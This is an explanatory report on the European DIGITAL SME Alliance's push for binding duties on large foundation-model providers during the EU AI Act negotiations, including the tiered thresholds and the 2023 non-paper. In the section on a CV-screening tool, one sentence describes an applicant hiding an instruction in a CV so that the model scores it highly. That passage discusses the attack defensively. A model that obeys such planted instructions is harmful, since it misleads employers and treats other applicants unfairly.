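# The European DIGITAL SME Alliance and the rules for foundation models in the EU AI Act

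## Who is the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, and what was being negotiated in 2023?

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance is a Brussels association that lobbies the European Union on behalf of small technology firms. The EU defines an SME, or small or medium-sized enterprise, as a firm that has fewer than 250 staff and stays under set financial limits. In 2023 negotiators were working on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One of the hardest disputes was whether the companies that make the largest AI models should have binding duties of their own, and the alliance took a side. Negotiators called these models foundation models because they learn from broad data and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

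The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted strict rules for the dominant providers of foundation models and lighter ones for small firms. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists lower compliance costs and "the strict regulation of AI foundation models" as aims.

### An association of associations

A European association of crafts and small businesses (now SMEunited) started the alliance in 2007, after a public argument over software patents. It was first called the Pan European ICT & eBusiness Network for SMEs and took its present name in 2016. Signumi's *European DIGITAL SME Alliance* profile, drawn from Belgian company data, gives 13 August 2008 as the founding date of the legal entity, an international non-profit association. The profile's list of administrators includes two people relevant to the events of 2023, the president, Oliver Grün, and the secretary general, Sebastiano Toffaletti.

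The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's members are mostly other associations. On its *About us* page, the alliance says it has 30 national and regional associations behind it, in the EU and nearby countries. Its *Members & Partners* list has six full members, including BITMi in Germany and BASSCOM in Bulgaria, and fifteen associate members, a few of which are networks with members of their own. Some of these bodies come from outside the software business. The Italian full member, CNA, is a general confederation of crafts and small firms, Skillnet Ireland is a national agency for workplace training, and the Italian network includes an association of companies that build and maintain lifts.

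The alliance says that it represents more than 45,000 firms. That figure counts the firms behind its member organisations, so it does not mean that 45,000 firms joined the alliance or voted on its positions. The number is also uncertain, since the *European DIGITAL SME Alliance* entry on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform gives around 20,000, possibly an older count. The alliance's *Become a Member* page adds 600,000 employees and 5 billion in yearly revenue, which works out at little more than 8,000 per employee, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong. The evidence supports little more than the wording in the broadcaster DW's coverage of the dispute, *What does the EU's AI Act mean for Europe's SMEs?* (Bathke, 2023), which says that the alliance "claims to represent" the 45,000.

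The alliance's finances are modest. According to Signumi, its gross margin was about €779,000 in 2022, €1.2 million in 2023 and €1.4 million in 2024, while its staff grew from the equivalent of 12 full-time posts to 20. It made a small profit in 2023 and lost about €83,000 in 2024. The data don't include turnover or a breakdown of income. The alliance takes part in EU-funded projects, including a training academy for generative AI, but it is unclear how its budget divides between EU grants, membership fees and other money.

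### A law built around uses

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act that sorted AI by what people use it for. The Act would have banned a few uses and imposed heavy duties on others it classed as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. Some lower-risk uses would have required only transparency, and most AI would have faced little or no regulation. The Commission estimated that high-risk applications would make up no more than 5 to 15 per cent of the total, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024).

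The design follows EU product safety law, which puts the main duties on the manufacturer of the finished product. In the AI Act, those duties fell on the company that put an AI system on the market. A firm that supplied only a component, such as a pre-trained model, had to do little more than cooperate "as appropriate". The Commission assumed that the system's maker would get the information it needed from its suppliers. As Kutterer points out, the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, trained for one task such as classifying images.

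A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme, because the risk category depends on the use and the model has no specific use when it is built. The same language model can draft a birthday speech or rank job applicants, and only the second use is high-risk. By the time somebody picks the use, the company that built the model has already chosen the training data and run or skipped the safety tests.

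Large providers argued against rules for the models themselves. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, cites minutes of a March 2023 meeting in which Microsoft asked the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) similarly argues that safety and the effect on fundamental rights depend on the specific application, so rules for the underlying technology abandon the Act's risk-based logic. Kutterer disagrees, arguing that some risks of very capable models are not tied to any single use, and that a law addressing them covers more risks but is still risk-based. Google's argument is correct for harms that depend heavily on the setting, such as those from a biased hiring tool, but it is weaker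 for a defect that every product built on the model inherits.

### Provider, deployer and downstream provider

Bathke describes a product that helps to keep the roles apart. Cequence.io, a Slovak start-up, sells contract-management software with a chatbot. A customer asks whether a certain step would trigger a penalty with a supplier, and the chatbot searches thousands of contracts and answers with links to the relevant clauses. A foundation model powers it. Suppose that a large AI company supplied that model:

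- The AI company is the **provider** of the model, because it developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name.
- Cequence.io is the provider of the chatbot, which is an AI system. Since it builds on a model, it is also a **downstream provider**.
- A factory whose purchasing staff consult the chatbot is a **deployer**. The 2021 proposal called such firms "users".

In 2023 the alliance used "deployers" more loosely, often for firms in the position of Cequence.io. Others did the same, including Corporate Europe Observatory, which writes of Big Tech's attempts to pass responsibility to "downstream deployers", by which it largely means companies that turn models into applications. The drafters had not settled their terms either. On 28 November 2023, a negotiating text titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union,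 2023) still had a placeholder instead of a definition for "downstream provider of an AI system".

Not all firms in this position shared the alliance's view. Martin Ragan, co-founder of Cequence.io, told Bathke that he leaned towards less regulation of foundation models, because an American rival might copy an idea and reach the market while a European firm waited for approval.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

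After the Commission proposes a law, the elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, amend it. Member states take six-month turns chairing the Council, and the country in the chair (the presidency) writes the compromise texts.

General-purpose AI first appeared in these texts in late 2021, when the Slovenian presidency added an Article 52a. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, the article imposed duties only once someone put such AI to a use that the Act covered. In 2022 the French presidency instead extended certain high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes. The Council kept this approach in the negotiating position it adopted under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022, but left the details to a later implementing act by the Commission. Kutterer reads this as a way to avoid a clash between governments whose views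 were diverging, and also notes a large gap in the text, since a provider could escape the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms.

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT only days before. The Parliament was slower, so it had time to react. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating AI that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". The Parliament dropped the idea and on 14 June 2023 instead adopted a new Article 28b, which set duties for foundation models regardless of how they would be used. It defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI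 Act* (2023).

Article 28b would have required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document the risks they could not remove. They would also have had to register each model in an EU database before release, according to *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* on the law blog Inside Privacy. Providers of models that generate text or images would have had to disclose that the content came from AI, guard against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

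The Council focused on general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk settings, while the Parliament focused on the model before anyone had built a product on it. The choice mattered to downstream companies because only the Parliament's text put firm duties on their suppliers in the law itself.

### The Spanish presidency's tiers

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and led the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree the final text. To address the split, it proposed a tiered approach, with more duties for the most capable or most widely used models. In a note of 17 October, the presidency asked governments for early views before the fourth trilogue a week later. The note is another paper in the Council of the European Union's series *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

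The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement from an association of AI companies, describes the October plan. Every foundation model would need documentation, benchmark evaluation and internal red-teaming (testers attack the model to find its weak points). "Very capable" models, which the presidency wanted to identify by computing power, would face extra duties. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the extra duties under consideration included regular outside vetting and checks by independent auditors. It cites an estimate by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that about ten providers would fall into this group. A third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of business or retail users.

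Computing power is measured in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations, added up over the whole training run. (The European AI Forum defines FLOPs as operations per second, which is a speed.) The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported a threshold of 45 million users for foundation models, the figure at which the EU's Digital Services Act classes an online platform as very large. The European AI Forum's more detailed account ties user counts to the third tier instead.

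The table follows the thresholds through the autumn, including two texts from after the talks broke down.

| Date in 2023 | Text | Computing power | Business users | End users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | Presidency's three-tier plan | Test for "very capable" models, figure to be defined | Test for widely used systems | Test for widely used systems; 45 million in press reports |
| 5 November | Presidency draft | Commission to set the criteria within 18 months | As for computing power | As for computing power |
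| 19 November | Commission compromise | Initial test for "systemic risk" | – | – |
| 28 November | Presidency draft | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | At least 10,000 registered in the EU | No fixed figure |

In the last of these drafts, meeting either test brought a model under the presumption, though its provider could argue for an exception. Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP before settling on 10²⁵ in December.

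Industry disliked the thresholds from the start. The European AI Forum, joined by the German model developer Aleph Alpha and two other firms, argued that training compute does not measure how dangerous a model is and that any fixed number would soon need updating. The group accepted tiers in principle but wanted them based on openness, with outside testing and audits only for closed models. Google added that more compute makes a model more capable only if its architecture, training method and data stay the same, and that nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release. It preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

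The technical criticism was fair, and Kutterer too expects any compute threshold to become outdated. But Google conceded that the tests it preferred were not yet commonly established, and it wanted the details worked out in voluntary codes. If lawmakers had waited for those tests, the law would have had no usable dividing line in 2023. Of the two measures, user numbers came closer to the alliance's concern with dominant suppliers, because they reflect a model's market reach even if it was comparatively cheap to train.

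### The breakdown of 10 November

Taylor Wessing reported that a deal on tiers looked likely after the fourth trilogue on 24 October, but according to the Council of the European Union's record, the negotiators explored options on foundation models without agreeing on any. The presidency's draft of 5 November would have required all providers of foundation models to supply technical documentation and proof of copyright compliance. It would also have required registration, audits and an assessment of systemic risks for the most powerful models. The Council still wanted to let the Commission define "most powerful", while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act.

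A plan for supervision followed two days later. The law firm Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) says the plan would give the Commission exclusive powers to investigate certain breaches, demand access to a model and impose sanctions.

At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy came out against any binding rules for foundation models. They favoured codes of conduct instead, which they set out in a non-paper (an informal position document) later that month. Taylor Wessing attributes the change to pressure from national AI companies, chiefly Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese competitors. Mistral, one of the firms the governments wanted to protect from the rules, was itself a small company by headcount, with eighteen people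 at the time according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

The Parliament's representatives ended their meeting with the Council two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Taylor Wessing also dates this to 9 November, but Verfassungsblog dates the deadlock to Friday 10 November. That matches the recollection of Kai Zenner, digital policy adviser to Axel Voss, who was there. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Zenner said the following Wednesday that if anyone had asked him "last Friday as we in Parliament left the room", he would have put the chances of the Act passing at "maybe 0% or 10%".

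## Why did an association of small firms want rules for large model providers?

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had been calling for duties on the makers of large models for about a year when the talks broke down in November 2023. Under the Commission's proposal, a small firm that built a high-risk product on somebody else's model would have been responsible for the whole product, including the model, which it could not inspect. The alliance wanted the model's maker to share that responsibility. It came to this argument gradually, and its first complaints about the AI Act were about other things.

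### How the position formed

The alliance welcomed the Commission's proposal the day it came out in April 2021. In *Artificial Intelligence Act*, it praised the focus on high-risk AI and the plan for "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out new applications under a regulator's supervision.

By October the alliance was more critical. It published a position paper by its task force on AI and standards, which it summarised in *European AI Act*. Before selling a high-risk product, a company would have to put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements. One of the alliance's concerns was that a complex and expensive procedure would push small firms' products off the market. It described the check as one "with a public body", which overstates the burden, because the draft let many providers carry it out themselves.

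The alliance also objected to the role of technical standards. A company that followed the official European standards would be presumed to comply with the law, so whoever wrote the standards would largely decide what the law required in practice. The alliance said that larger companies dominated the writing of standards.

The paper's other concern was liability. Many small firms build on openly available tools and algorithms, and the alliance asked whether someone who publishes an algorithm for anyone to use would be responsible for what others made with it. In 2021, then, the alliance was worried about small firms that supply components, while a year later it was worried about those that buy them. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a Brussels association for the digital industry, also thought that the draft divided responsibility badly. It asked for a new allocation of duties between providers and users,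 and expected the product safety approach to be hard for smaller software companies.

The Council of the European Union had changed its text in between. Under Article 52a of its draft of 29 November 2021, a company that built a general-purpose system into a high-risk product would take on the provider's duties, and the system's supplier would have none.

In 2022 the alliance collected signatures for an open letter with seven demands. Most concerned help for small firms, such as legal guidance, lower fines, mandatory sandboxes and a place in standard-setting. The sixth was for balanced obligations. On its *Future Technologies & Artificial Intelligence* page, the alliance complained of "an effort to push responsibility from the large technology developers" to smaller providers and users. It did not name an article, but Article 52a fits the description. The alliance reported in *AI Act Open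 Letter Supporting AI Innovators* that sixty companies and business associations had signed, and it presented the letter to the members of Parliament working on the Act.

The alliance set out its full argument in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, published on 5 October 2022. Eight days earlier, ten industry associations led by BSA (2022), which represents software companies, had urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. The alliance blamed Big Tech for this lobbying. It also cited a letter in which three members of Parliament said that large technology companies used shell organisations to pose as representatives of small firms. The alliance took its position before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

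### The case for compliance at the source

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance argued that very few companies can afford to develop the most advanced models, while hundreds of smaller ones may come to depend on them. It gave no figures, but The Future Society's estimate of about ten providers in the top tier of the Spanish plan is consistent with its claim. Mistral, however, trained a large model with few staff. The alliance added that the leading developers were not European, so rules that favoured them would also make Europe more dependent on foreign technology.

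Small firms usually use these models through an application programming interface (API). The firm's software sends text to the provider's servers and receives the model's answer. The firm does not receive the model, its training data or the records of its tests, and the provider can change the model at any time. A firm that downloads an open model can keep using one version and test it thoroughly, but it often still cannot see the training data.

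The alliance thought that if the law placed all the duties on the firm at the end of the chain, compliance would be very expensive at best. At worst it would be impossible, because the firm would need information that only the model's developer has, and would depend on that developer's "good faith" to get it.

One check by a model's provider costs less than hundreds of checks by the firms that build on the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 firms use the same model and each would spend €20,000 examining it. Together they would spend €6 million on much the same work. If the provider can do that work once for €2 million and share the results, the saving is €4 million. The saving applies only to the work that all 300 firms have in common. A firm that sells a hiring tool must still test how the model handles CVs, and those tests are no use to a firm that sells a medical device.

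The arithmetic also depends on there being a single source. The regulation think tank CERRE (2025) describes supply chains in which models build on each other's outputs and companies combine several models and services in one product. Checking each model separately would not show how they behave together, so more of the checking would stay with the company that combines them.

The alliance therefore concluded that providers of large models should carry "a fair share of the burden" and make their systems conform to European requirements "as much as possible" before selling them. This demand does not specify how to divide the duties.

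### A CV-screening tool under the 2021 draft

Suppose a firm of 20 people sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, using another company's language model through an API. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use. Under Article 28 of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the firm would have had all the duties of a provider because it sold a high-risk system under its own name. The alliance named five articles that it expected small firms to struggle with.

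| Draft article | What the firm could do alone | What it would need from the model's provider |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | List the ways the tool could harm applicants, test it on typical vacancies, tell employers about the remaining risks | The model's known weaknesses and the results of the provider's own tests |
| 10, data | Check the CVs it uses for testing or extra training, and look for bias in the rankings | Where the training data came from, how the provider prepared them, and which biases it looked for |
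| 11, technical documentation | Describe the tool, its purpose and the firm's own tests | A description of how the provider designed, trained and tested the model |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Measure and declare the tool's accuracy, screen CVs for attempts at manipulation | Protection against tampering with the training data, and notice before the model changes |
| 17, quality management | Write procedures for its own design, testing, record-keeping and incident reports | Little beyond notice of faults and changes |

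The alliance's claim that compliance would be impossible is most convincing for Article 10, which required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Without seeing the model's training data, the firm could not tell whether the data met this standard. It could only test the finished tool for bias, for example by submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the scores. The draft even let providers process sensitive personal data for bias detection, with safeguards, where strictly necessary. The lack of information is also a problem under Article 11, because the firm cannot document details it has not been given.

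The firm could meet only part of Article 15 on its own. An applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to give a high score. The firm could filter out known tricks of this kind, but only the model's provider could make the model itself more resistant. If the provider replaced the model in June, accuracy figures from March might no longer hold.

The claim is weakest for Article 17. The alliance correctly argued that small firms could not guarantee that the model's developer had a satisfactory quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. But the article required such a system only of the company selling the high-risk product, in proportion to its size, and did not expressly make that company vouch for its suppliers. A strict regulator might have read that duty into the article's section on data management, though this was not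 the obvious reading.

By the time the alliance published its statement, the Council had already discussed a partial solution. In the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), the French presidency proposed applying Articles 9, 10, 11 and 15, but not Article 17, to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes. Their providers would also have had to give "necessary information" to companies building high-risk products, with protection for trade secrets. This closely matches the table's last column. Providers that excluded high-risk uses could have opted out, but only if they acted in good faith and did not have sufficient reason to expect misuse.

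The French draft also exempted small and medium-sized providers of general-purpose systems from all these duties, including the duty to share information. If the CV firm had bought its model from a company the size of Mistral, the new article would probably not have helped it. The alliance wanted both lighter rules for small providers and more help for small firms downstream, but these aims conflict in this case.

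### What compliance might have cost

All the published figures are estimates, and several come from one study that the Brussels think tank CEPS led for the Commission. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. For a firm of 20 people, maintenance alone would cost about as much as another salary. CEPS stressed that only a firm with no such system would pay the full amount, that later products would cost less, and that the requirement covered only high-risk AI, which it assumed to be 10 per cent of systems.

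These conditions often went unmentioned in the political debate. In its *Joint statement* (2023), DIGITALEUROPE put the cost of bringing a single AI-enabled product to market at "well over €300,000" for a firm of 50 people. It attributed the figure to Commission data but did not mention that the main costs apply only to high-risk products. The amount is close to the top of the CEPS range for a quality management system and may well come from it. The Commission left the cost of quality management out of its impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), officials said that most companies making AI already had such systems. That is less likely to be true of a young firm with 20 employees.

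The method of calculation affects the estimate even more. In *The AI Act*, a December 2022 guest post on the alliance's website, Pellegrino described Intellera Consulting's cost estimates for a hypothetical company with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. The total was €301,200 when based on the cost of developing software and the compliance work itself. It fell to €229,444 if European innovation hubs and testing centres helped, but rose to about €4 million when the consultants calculated costs as a share of the AI's market value.

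Ireland's Department of Enterprise notes in *AI Act* that the Commission's test of the effects on SMEs concluded that the Act would not affect most of them, so most small firms would have paid none of these costs. The alliance's argument matters most for the minority that sell high-risk products. The estimates do not show how much of those firms' costs would come from examining a model they had bought.

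### Objections to the argument

During the dispute of November 2023, the German digital industry association Bitkom argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) that a model's provider cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of applications that others build on it. This is largely correct for the CV tool. The language model's provider does not know which vacancies the tool will be used for, or whether a person will check the rankings before rejecting anyone. The French draft would have added to the difficulty by requiring providers to consider every possible high-risk use, whereas the Act otherwise referred to the intended purpose.

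However, a provider can record where its training data came from, test for common biases and guard against tampering before it has any customers. The Act's list of high-risk uses was also public, so a provider could foresee that somebody might use its model for a listed purpose such as hiring. Bitkom's objection is a good reason not to move every duty to the model's provider, but the alliance had not asked for that.

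Duties on the model's provider would not have released the CV firm from its own, which is a more awkward point for the alliance. The firm would still have sold a high-risk product under its own name, and would still have needed risk management, testing, documentation and a quality management system. The alliance could reply that it had promised lower costs, not zero costs, and that a small firm could carry out the remaining duties. But under the French draft, the small firm would still have been responsible for all of the quality management, the item behind the best-known cost figures. The savings would therefore probably have been smaller than those figures suggest, and the alliance's case rests more on the information small firms lacked than on cost.

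Large providers might also have raised their prices to cover their compliance costs. The European Commission accepted in its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal that regulation can have this effect, and gave it as a reason to limit the duties to high-risk systems. In the invented example above, passing on the full €2 million would cost each of the 300 firms about €6,700, much less than the €20,000 each would have spent alone. A provider with few rivals could charge more than that, though it could also raise its prices without a new law. Even if the provider passed on the full cost, the CV firm would get information about the training data that it could not produce itself.

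## What did the alliance ask for in late 2023, and why did it object to self-regulation?

France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper on 18 November 2023, eight days after the talks broke down. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance replied shortly before the 6 December trilogue. It wanted an independent body to check the largest models, and little or no regulation for models from smaller companies.

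### The non-paper

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, Italy, France and Germany started from the position that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They were open to rules for general-purpose AI systems, but for the foundation models underneath, they rejected "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They also opposed a two-tier approach.

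The one compulsory element of the governments' "mandatory self-regulation" was the model card, a document that explains how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. Developers would have to write a card for each foundation model and make it available. The governments' examples of its contents were the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training), the intended use, possible limitations, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming for security. The cards would follow best practice among developers, so the industry would largely set the standard.

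Enforcement would have been weak. An AI governance body "could" help to write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected breaches. There would be no penalties at first. After an observation period of unspecified length, the EU could set up sanctions if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules without correcting the problem. It would first have to analyse the failures and assess the likely impact. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that sanctions could follow repeated breaches, but the text provided only for designing a sanction system at that point.

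The governments argued that Europe needed rules under which its own AI companies could grow. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that regulation should cover applications and not technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economy ministry, said the technical and legal terrain was not yet defined. That uncertainty was a reasonable argument against writing detailed technical rules into the law in 2023. It does not explain why breaching a basic duty to document a model should carry no penalty, since the governments already had a good idea of what the documents should contain.

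According to Euronews' *EU AI Act*, which carried the Reuters report, the governments also feared that rules for large providers alone would make smaller European ones look less trustworthy and lose customers, so they wanted the same rules of conduct for everyone. This reasoning does not appear in the non-paper, and the Reuters report gives no evidence for it. The report also attributes the idea of binding only major providers to the European Parliament, but the Parliament's June text covered all providers of foundation models, so the fear fits the Spanish presidency's tiers better.

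The fear is still plausible, because a company that builds a hiring tool may prefer a model that an outside body has examined. But a small provider could avoid the problem by volunteering for the same examination, if the law allowed it. Unlike its larger competitors, it could then choose whether to be examined.

### Two versions of the alliance's reply

On 4 December, Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023) quoted the alliance's call for "clear and strict obligations" to address power imbalances in the market. The alliance said compliance should happen "at the source, where most risks for fundamental rights and safety stem from". It warned that if the EU weakened the duties for very large models, small firms would either be unable to comply with the Act or find it harder to innovate.

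*Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, a statement on the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's website, also dates from just before the trilogue. Its tone is milder, and it contains none of the phrases above. In it, the alliance welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that make foundation models, and warned against overregulating a digital economy made up mostly of small firms. The phrase "the associations believe" appears at one point, so the text may have begun as a joint statement with another organisation. The alliance may also have revised an earlier version.

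Both versions call for third-party conformity assessments of large providers' models, but they justify this differently. The argument that most risks come from the model does not support lighter rules for small providers, since a flawed model from a small company is dangerous too. In the website version, the alliance's president, Oliver Grün, argued that "we should only regulate applications on a risk basis", and models only "if they dominate the market". His argument supports lighter rules for small providers because it is about market power.

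Grün's view was also close to that of the three governments. Both wanted the Act to focus on applications and wanted to protect new European models from heavy regulation, but they disagreed about the dominant providers.

| Issue | The three governments | The alliance (website version) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Regulate according to risk | Regulate according to risk, with a precise definition of "high-risk" |
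| Largest foundation models | Code of conduct and model card | Third-party conformity assessment |
| Models from start-ups and medium-sized firms | Code of conduct and model card | Deregulation |
| Separate tiers | Opposed | In favour, with three thresholds |
| Penalties for model providers | None at first | Not specified |

The alliance wanted an independent body to assess the foundation model on which a product was built, even though the model had no high-risk purpose of its own. This went further than the Commission's draft, under which the CV-screening firm from the earlier example could have assessed its own high-risk product. The alliance did not say which requirements the assessor should test, and in 2023 there were few agreed tests for such models.

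### What counts as "very large"?

The alliance wanted to define very large models by computing power, number of end users and number of business users. It said this followed the approach of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. That law presumes that a platform is a "gatekeeper" if, among other things, it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The law has no threshold for computing power. The Spanish presidency's drafts had one, and the alliance's list closely resembles the tests in those drafts.

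The alliance called the thresholds "complementary" but proposed no figures and did not explain whether a model had to exceed one of them or all three. If one was enough, a start-up that trained a very large model could face a full assessment before it had any customers. A popular model that was cheap to train would avoid that assessment if it had to exceed all three, even if thousands of small firms depended on it. The number of business users was the most useful test for the alliance's purposes because it is the closest measure of how many downstream companies there are.

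### The 58 per cent figure

The alliance also asked for a precise definition of high-risk applications, and its reasoning implies that it wanted a narrower one. Citing researchers it did not name, it wrote that up to 58 per cent of AI systems could be high-risk under the original definition, which would force many innovative small firms out of the market.

The figure matches one in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), a study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. appliedAI took 106 examples of AI from a public library, covering ten business functions, including marketing, accounting and human resources. Using a method developed with partner companies, it assessed whether each example would be prohibited, high-risk or low-risk under the drafts of the Act at the time. It classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42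 per cent as low-risk, and found one system that the Act might prohibit. It could not classify the other 40 per cent.

The alliance's 58 per cent is the sum of the high-risk and unclear groups. It would be correct only if every unclear case turned out to be high-risk, but appliedAI noted, after discussions with European institutions, that most of them could fall into the lower category. appliedAI also described its examples as illustrative. Each one counted once regardless of how many companies used such a system, and the study left out many specialised uses in particular products and industries. It therefore cannot show what share of AI systems on the market would be high-risk.

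The 40 per cent is more useful to the alliance's case. For example, appliedAI could not tell whether the law would treat predictive maintenance software, which warns that a machine is wearing out, as a "safety component". It assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk category to be safe. If so, vague definitions would impose costs even on firms whose products were not high-risk. This supports a clearer definition, though not necessarily a narrower one.

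The definition was already changing. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Byte by byte* that negotiators had agreed in principle in late October on a filter that would let providers decide for themselves, under set conditions, that a system on the high-risk list posed no significant risk. The Parliament's legal service objected that this left producers "wide room" to decide, and civil society groups called it a dangerous loophole. The filter offered the alliance's members some of the relief they wanted.

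### Would self-regulation have shifted responsibility?

The alliance objected mainly that the non-paper would shift responsibility for compliance to small firms downstream. The researcher Jascha Bareis similarly argued on Verfassungsblog that it would move "all compliance and liability costs" from the biggest AI companies to the businesses and public agencies that use their models.

The objection is largely fair, although "all" is an exaggeration. Compared with the Parliament's text or the presidency's tiers, the main alternatives in November 2023, the non-paper would have removed binding duties from model providers. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, however, downstream firms already had nearly all the duties, and the non-paper would have given them the benefit of a model card. Bareis also wrote that the plan had no external check or sanctioning mechanism, but it did include a body that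 could check the cards and the possibility of later sanctions, though both were weak.

The governments answered that codes of conduct would ensure the necessary "flow of information in the value chain". For the CV-screening firm, this would have been a real improvement on the 2021 proposal, because it could have used the provider's bias studies and list of limitations in its own risk management and documentation. But the governments' examples did not include the origin of the training data, which the firm needed most, or advance notice of changes to the model. If a model card was vague, the firm could complain to the governance body and wait for it to act. The best argument for the alliance's position is that the firm could be fined if its own product broke the law, while its supplier faced no penalty for a poor card.

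The non-paper would have based its model cards on best practice among foundation model developers, but there was also reason to doubt that this would produce good cards. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a Stanford University study which found that these developers "rarely disclose adequate information" about their data, computing power and deployment.

Bitkom defended the plan for mandatory self-regulation in *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), arguing that it did not mean an absence of rules. Companies, researchers and civil society would write standards together. Bitkom argued that these standards could be very specific and could change with the technology, while fixed rules in the Act would soon be out of date. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of the law, but the law could have made disclosure compulsory and left the details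 to a code.

The Parliament's negotiators were considering something similar. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, they were open to a code of conduct if the Act also contained some basic obligations, such as giving other companies the technical information they needed to comply. They also wanted binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models that posed systemic risks. At a meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency answered that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

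The Parliament's idea would have addressed the small firms' lack of information more directly than the alliance's main demand. The CV-screening firm could learn from a third-party assessment that a model had passed, but not where its training data came from. In its website statement, the alliance did not ask for a separate duty to share such information, though this had been central to its argument in 2022.

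### Business was divided

Several large associations supported the governments' direction. In its joint statement of 23 November, DIGITALEUROPE welcomed moves to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency standards, and argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable". According to Mobile World Live's *Digital groups urge EU to give AI a fighting chance*, 32 associations backed the statement. Bitkom opposed tiers, arguing that a model's size does not show how risky it is. CCIA Europe, which represents computer and internet companies, had joined 14 other associations in asking for rules only on high-risk applications.

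DIGITALEUROPE wanted companies to divide responsibilities among themselves, which could work between companies of similar size. But a firm of 20 people that buys access to a model from a global provider will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms, which is the kind of power imbalance the alliance complained about.

Other business groups were closer to the alliance. In Berlinboxx's *Einigung im AI-Act* (2023), published on 4 October, the German associations BVMW, for small and medium-sized businesses, and BVDW, for the digital economy, warned against putting responsibility one-sidedly on downstream companies. This was six weeks before the non-paper, so they were not responding to it. DIHK, which represents the German chambers of commerce, wanted a moderate approach that would neither release model developers from responsibility entirely nor overregulate them. It thought the G7's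 code of conduct, on which the three governments wanted to build, should not replace transparency requirements for foundation models.

The German AI Association (2023), with more than 400 members, including model developers and firms that build on models, took a position in between. It opposed tiers and agreed with the governments that the Act should focus on applications. But it also wanted a defined list of minimum requirements for model developers, including enough documentation for their customers to comply.

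Its argument about liability adds to the alliance's case. Without good documentation, a downstream firm cannot judge the legal risk it takes on. The largest model developers can offer to cover their customers' legal costs, but smaller European developers may not be able to afford to do the same, so customers would choose the large developers. Weak documentation rules could therefore harm the European model companies that the governments wanted to protect.

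Liability also worried small businesses outside the software industry. Margarete Rudzki of the German Confederation of Crafts and Small Businesses gave Bathke the example of an AI-powered garage door that malfunctions and injures a neighbour's child, and asked who would be liable. Martin Ragan, the start-up founder who preferred less regulation of foundation models, was also wary of reporting duties. But he thought regulation could help his company if it made customers more confident that their data were safe.

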